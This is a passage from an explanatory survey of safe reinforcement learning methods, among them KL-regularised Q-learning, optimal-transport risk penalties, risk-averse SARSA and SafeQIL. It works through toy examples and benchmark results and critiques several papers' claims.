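The formula gives almost the highest Q-value when τ is close to zero, and almost the average Q-value under the reference policy when τ is very large. In state S of the two-state problem, the ordinary Q-values are 17.38 for the safe action and 18.10 for the risky one. If the reference policy takes the risky action 5% of the time, the formula gives 17.43 at τ = 1 and 17.80 at τ = 0.1, while the ordinary update would use 18.10.

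The policy that goes with these values is

π(a | s) = b(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / τ ) / Σₐ′ b(a′ | s) exp( Q(s, a′) / τ )

The learned policy starts from the reference policy's probabilities and raises those of actions with high Q-values. Lim and colleagues prove that exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the new update, but they leave out a proof that learning from samples converges to those values.

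An action with b(a | s) = 0 would drop out of both formulas, which would make the method a mask. Lim and colleagues avoid zeros by mixing in a small share η of random choice:

smoothed b(a | s) = (1 − η) b(a | s) + η / (number of actions)

Smoothing the reference policy doesn't make training less safe, because the agent still collects its data with the original policy. But the formula for the final policy uses the smoothed version, so the deployed agent may take an action that the original policy never takes.

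### How strong the preference has to be

In the two-state problem, let the reference policy always take the safe action. With η = 0.1 and two actions, the smoothed reference policy takes the risky action with probability 0.05. Even the unsmoothed policy spends 9% of its discounted time in U, so the problem violates the assumption of a safe set, but it still shows how τ works.

Both actions work the same way from either state, so the value of U is always exactly 1 higher than the value of S. The risky action raises the chance of reaching U by 0.8, and its Q-value is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 higher than that of the safe action, whatever τ is. The policy formula then gives

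π(risky) / π(safe) = (0.05 / 0.95) × exp( 0.72 / τ )

| KL weight τ | Chance of the risky action | Discounted visits to U |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.43 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 80% |

At τ = 0.1, the agent behaves almost like the reward-only policy, which spends 81% of its discounted time in U, because the KL penalty is too small to outweigh the reward from visiting U. A policy that always takes the risky action incurs a penalty of τ ln 20, or about 3τ, at every step. At τ = 0.1 that is 0.3, while the extra visits to U add 0.72 to the reward per step compared with always taking the safe action.

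The visits change smoothly with τ, whereas with a fixed penalty on unsafe steps they jump between 9% and 81%. At τ = 0.43 the agent reaches the best possible return within a 25% budget. However, the designer has to find that value by trial and error, and it is only right for one set of rewards. If the reward in U rose from 2 to 3, the same τ would give 53%.

Making η smaller helps, but it may not keep the agent out of U. With η = 0.01, the smoothed reference policy takes the risky action only 0.5% of the time, but at τ = 0.1 the agent still spends 72% of its discounted time in U. The exponential in the policy formula can easily outweigh the action's small probability under the reference policy.

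The designer also has to deploy the policy from the formula. An agent that took the action with the highest Q-value would always choose the risky one, because its Q-value is 0.72 higher at every τ. The agent would then spend 81% of its discounted time in U, no matter how strong the penalty was in training.

These figures are for an agent that has tried the risky action often enough to learn its value. In the method as Lim and colleagues describe it, if the reference policy never takes the risky action, the agent gets no data about it, and the table entries for that action keep their starting values. If those values are 0, the agent will almost never take the risky action, because the safe one is worth more than 10. If they are 20, at τ = 1 the agent will take it about half the time in S. A neural network has no such entries, so its estimates for untried actions depend on how it generalises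 from the actions that were tried.

A reference policy that is less safe than the designer believes causes a different problem. If it takes the risky action 20% of the time, following it exactly would mean spending 23% of discounted time in U. With η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the learned policy spends 36% there. Raising τ only lowers this to about 26%, because a stronger penalty moves the agent closer to the smoothed reference policy but doesn't make it safer than that policy.

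### FrozenLake and CartPole

Lim and colleagues first tested safe-support Q-learning on a 4 × 4 version of FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for falling into a hole. They compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, using one reference policy written by hand and another learned from safe runs. Over five random seeds, both methods reached the goal more often than the reference policy. Safe-support Q-learning improved faster and varied less between seeds. Its Q-values rose steadily along the safe paths, while those of ordinary Q-learning were more uniform and too high near the holes.

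Both methods learned from the same safe data, so neither visited a hole during training. The experiment therefore can't show how often a freely exploring Q-learning agent would have fallen into one.

FrozenLake is also an easy test of how the agent handles untried actions. The Q-values of these actions stayed at their starting value of zero, which happens to be correct for an action that always ends in a hole, because the episode ends there without reward. The agent would not have this advantage in a task where unsafe states give high rewards or the Q-values start high.

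The second task was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It gets a reward of 1 for each step, up to 500, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart goes out of bounds. Lim and colleagues count any angle beyond 9° as unsafe. Their reference policy imitates a PID controller, a standard feedback controller, with some randomness added.

They compared their method with a deep Q-network and several methods for learning from a fixed dataset, again using five seeds. Some of these methods also keep the agent close to the data. For example, CQL lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data, and BCQ considers only actions similar to those in the data. Lim and colleagues stress that such methods were built to avoid errors in the Q-values, and staying close to the data makes an agent safe only if the data are safe.

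When the agent could only push left or right, safe-support Q-learning reached the best possible score with both kinds of reference policy, while most other methods were unstable or failed to learn. Safe-support Q-learning also learned steadily when the agent could choose any force and the reference policy came from the controller.

The method scored much worse when the agent could choose any force and the reference policy was estimated from a dataset, and its Q-values no longer matched the returns the agent earned. Lim and colleagues blame errors in the estimated reference policy. Some other methods did better because they could extend what they had learned to actions outside the data. The estimate can also make an agent less safe, because a network fitted to safe runs may still give some probability to actions that lead out of the safe set. Lim and colleagues therefore don't let this version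 of the reference policy act during training.

To compare safety fairly, the researchers saved each agent every 100 episodes, grouped the saved agents by return and measured the maximum pole angle in each episode. At most levels of return, safe-support Q-learning had smaller maximum angles than the other methods. It also had fewer episodes in which the pole passed 9°. When it used the estimated reference policy and could choose the force freely, it again looked safe but was too cautious to do the task well.

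Even so, CartPole can't show whether the method avoids unsafe states that give high reward. Once the pole tilts past 9°, the episode is close to ending, so reward and safety mostly agree, and the angles fell for all the methods as their returns rose. The controller behind the reference policy also keeps the pole nearly upright, so any method that stays close to that policy should produce small angles.

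### Matching a preferred pattern of visits

The KL penalty compares actions, but a small change in actions can greatly change how often the policy visits each state, as it did for the simulated diabetes patients. Another approach compares these visit frequencies directly with a distribution that the designer prefers.

*Optimal transport* measures the difference between two distributions by the least effort needed to turn one into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the effort depends on how much sand has to move and how far. The KL divergence ignores how far apart two states are. It can also be undefined if the agent visits states that the preferred distribution leaves out, but optimal transport still works in that case.

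*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (2023), by Ali Baheri, proposes a modified Q-learning algorithm that keeps the agent's long-run visits close to a preferred distribution over states. *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning* (2024), by Zahra Shahrooei and Baheri, develops the idea. Experts provide a distribution that gives safer states a larger share of visits. The algorithm computes the most efficient way to turn the agent's long-run distribution of visits into the experts' one, and adds a term to the Q-learning update that favours transitions to safer states.

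Suppose the preferred distribution for the two-state problem puts 25% of visits in U, and the two states are one unit apart. If the agent spends a long-run share p of its time in U, the transport distance is the difference between p and 25%, and the agent would maximise

1 + p − w | p − 0.25 |

where w is the weight on the distance. If w is above 1, the best share is exactly 25%. A penalty of more than 1 on every unsafe step would instead push the agent down to 10%. If w is below 1, however, the distance has no effect and the agent spends 90% of its time in U.

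As with the penalty on excess visits, Q-learning can't maximise this formula directly, so the update uses the extra term in place of the distance. If that term settles to a fixed amount for each transition, it works like a change to the reward, and one of the four fixed policies will be optimal again, though none of them spends 25% of its time in U.

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance between states. Shahrooei and Baheri's 2024 method uses the squared distance. Suppose the preferred distribution puts every visit in one safe cell of a grid. An agent that spends 20% of its time in a cliff cell next to it has a transport distance of 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. An agent that spends the same share in a harmless cell five steps away has a transport distance of 0.2 × 5² = 5. By this measure, the agent in the cliff cell is much closer to safe behaviour. Zhu and colleagues include a badly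 chosen distance among the modelling choices that can make these methods fail.

### Risk-averse SARSA

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, try to detect risk from the learning process itself, without the experts' distribution. In each state, their agent converts its current Q-values into one probability distribution over the actions and converts the values it is updating towards into another. It then calculates the optimal transport plan for turning the first distribution into the second.

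Each action gets a *risk indicator* u(s, a). This is the probability that flows out of the action minus the probability that flows in, ignoring the sign, divided by the total transport distance for the state. Apart from some random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − β u(s, a)

where β sets how much the agent cares about risk. In one of their examples, β is 0.5. The action with the highest Q-value, 0.4, has an indicator of 0.62, which brings it down to 0.09. Another action with a Q-value of 0.3 has an indicator of only 0.37 and ends up at about 0.11, so the agent takes that one. The rest of the algorithm is SARSA, the on-policy method from the cliff-walking comparison.

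One experiment compared SARSA, Q-learning and risk-averse SARSA on a 10 × 10 grid with some slippery cells. Moving to a normal cell gives a reward of −1, hitting a wall gives −10, and a slippery cell gives a random reward between −12 and 10. In maps of the agents' visits, SARSA spent the most time on slippery cells, Q-learning less, and risk-averse SARSA the least. Risk-averse SARSA also had the highest average return, at −12.0, compared with −13.4 for Q-learning and −15.7 for SARSA.

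If every reward between −12 and 10 is equally likely, a slippery cell gives an average reward of −1, the same as a normal cell. An agent that maximises expected reward is therefore indifferent between the two, and Q-learning's visits to slippery cells don't show that it was seeking a high reward. In the two-state problem, U gives a higher average reward than S, so the agent has to give up reward to stay out of U, a trade-off that the slippery grid does not test.

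The cliff-walking test includes trap cells, which carry the agent down towards the cliff whatever it does. Falling off the cliff costs 49 and reaching the goal pays 101. Averaged over 50 seeds, the numbers of failures were:

| Grid | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.74 | 61.46 | 21.74 |
| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 196.94 | 77.56 | 30.14 |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | 523.64 | 362.66 | 196.48 |

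On the first grid, risk-averse SARSA had 70% fewer failures than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. Shahrooei and Baheri give the reductions as 35% and 30%, which doesn't match their own figures. They also write that the reductions were greater on the other two grids, but the reduction compared with Q-learning was smaller on both, at 61% and 46%.

This is a real improvement, but the failures probably include some from early in training, so they don't show how often the final policies would fall. The reward also penalises the cliff heavily, so all three agents already had a reason to avoid it.

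In a third test, a rover had to cross a grid where it couldn't see most of the obstacles. Risk-averse SARSA hit obstacles 5% less often than ordinary SARSA when the uncertainty was low, and 1% less often when it was high. On a larger grid, the two had the same number of collisions. Shahrooei and Baheri suggest that the indicator becomes unreliable when different states look alike to the agent.

### Unpredictable actions and harmful ones

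The risk indicator is meant to pick out actions with unpredictable results, which are not always the harmful ones. If the risky action in the two-state problem always led to U, it would be perfectly predictable. As the problem stands, each action leads to one state 90% of the time and to the other 10%, so both are equally unpredictable.

The formula for the indicator has another consequence. Write q(a) for an action's probability in the first distribution and p(a) for its probability in the second. Some of the probability, say k, stays with the action. The flow out is then q(a) − k and the flow in is p(a) − k, so the difference is

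| q(a) − p(a) |

The details of the transport plan cancel out because they affect only the total distance, which is the same for every action in the state. If a state has two actions, any probability one action loses goes to the other, so their indicators are always equal. In the two-state problem, β u(s, a) therefore lowers the values of both actions by the same amount, and risk-averse SARSA makes the same choices as ordinary SARSA, however large β is.

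Shahrooei and Baheri claim, as a theorem, that for any set of risky states, a large enough β reduces the long-run share of visits to that set by at least some constant factor, compared with a policy that ignores the indicator. The theorem requires that the agent keeps exploring every action and that its step sizes shrink in the usual way. An agent in the two-state problem can meet both conditions without visiting U any less, which contradicts the theorem.

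The proof goes wrong when it connects the indicator to the risky states. According to the proof, an action that often leads to risky states will "intuitively" build up a large indicator, because visits there force big corrections to the Q-values. But the indicator is calculated without any information about which states are risky. If the theorem held for every set, it would hold for both U and S. The agent would then have to visit both less often, which is impossible because their shares of visits always add up to 100%.

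The theorem might be true under an extra assumption, for example that the actions leading to risky states also have the most unstable Q-values. This may be roughly true near a cliff with traps, which would explain why the method did well there. Without such an assumption, only the experiments support the method.

### Learning what is safe from demonstrations

A designer may not be able to say which states are unsafe at all. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start from recordings of a person doing the task safely. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, knows the reward but never sees a cost. It trains a *discriminator*, a neural network that estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own experience. The agent then learns from a mixed reward:

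φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) ln φ(s)

In a state that looks like the demonstrations, φ is close to 1 and the agent receives nearly the full reward. In an unfamiliar state, φ is close to 0, so the agent loses most of the reward and receives a penalty.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state problem always takes the safe action and so spends 10% of the time in U, while the agent has spent 90% of its time there. An ideal discriminator would give φ = 0.1 in U and 0.9 in S. The mixed reward would be −1.87 in U and 0.89 in S, and the agent would learn to prefer S. But if the agent's visits came to match the demonstrator's, φ would be 0.5 in both states. The mixed reward would then be 0.65 in U and 0.15 in S, so U would again have the higher reward. The two rewards are equal when about 16% of the agent's experience is in U, which is more than the demonstrator's 10%.

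Besides using the mixed reward, SafeQIL finds the most similar demonstration state for each unfamiliar state and penalises the agent's Q-value for exceeding the estimated value of the demonstrator's action in that demonstration state. The paper's formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, presumably by mistake, since that would be the least similar state. SafeQIL also trains the Q-values directly on the demonstrations. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns Q-values together with a separate, randomised policy.

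Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a person steering by keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with plain SAC, which ignores safety, and with three other methods that learn from demonstrations. ICRL and VICRL try to infer the hidden constraints, and SAC-GAIL rewards the agent only for resembling the demonstrator. The table leaves out ICRL, which had a higher cost than SafeQIL on every task. The results are averages over three seeds:

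| Task | SAC: reward, cost | VICRL: reward, cost | SAC-GAIL: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Person: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5, 49.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 7.2, 44.8 | 5.3, 34.2 | 11.4, 0 |
| Point Circle | 58.8, 392.2 | 26.3, 5.5 | 11.9, 34.0 | 27.1, 29.3 | 24.3, 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5, 299.3 | −14.1, 34.7 | 0.1, 98.2 | −3.8, 70.1 | 14.1, 0 |
| Car Push | 1.5, 245.4 | −9.1, 55.8 | 0.8, 88.0 | −0.6, 57.2 | 7.5, 0 |

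SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with SAC, but it got 81% less reward on Point Goal and 54% less on Point Circle, and its reward was negative on the other two tasks. The human demonstrator had zero cost on every task and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four, so the agent had seen safe behaviour that it failed to reproduce.

No method was best on every task. VICRL was much safer than SafeQIL on Point Circle for about the same reward, but on Point Goal it had a higher cost than plain SAC. The standard deviation of SafeQIL's costs on Car Button was larger than their average, and three seeds are too few to decide which of two methods with similar results is better.

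Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on Point Goal to see what each contributed. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the average cost rose from 34.2 to 45.0. Without the limit based on similar demonstrated states, the average cost fell to 29.0, but the cost varied more between seeds, which they take as evidence that the limit makes the method more reliable. Without training on the demonstrations, the cost fell to 8.4, but the reward also fell, to −3.7.

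The discriminator measures how familiar a state is, which is only a proxy for safety. The agent therefore treats a harmless shortcut as unsafe if the person never took it, and may treat an unsafe state as safe if that state resembles a demonstrated one.

More demonstrations made SafeQIL worse, although in principle they should help with both problems. Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number from 40 to 80, 160 and 320, and SafeQIL's balance between reward and cost deteriorated on both of the tasks they checked. With 320 demonstrations on Point Goal, its cost plus one standard deviation was slightly higher than plain SAC's. They suspect that the person's habits changed between recording sessions, so the larger datasets showed different ways of handling the same situation, which would give SafeQIL conflicting limits for similar states. If they are right, 40 consistent demonstrations are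 more useful than 320 inconsistent ones.
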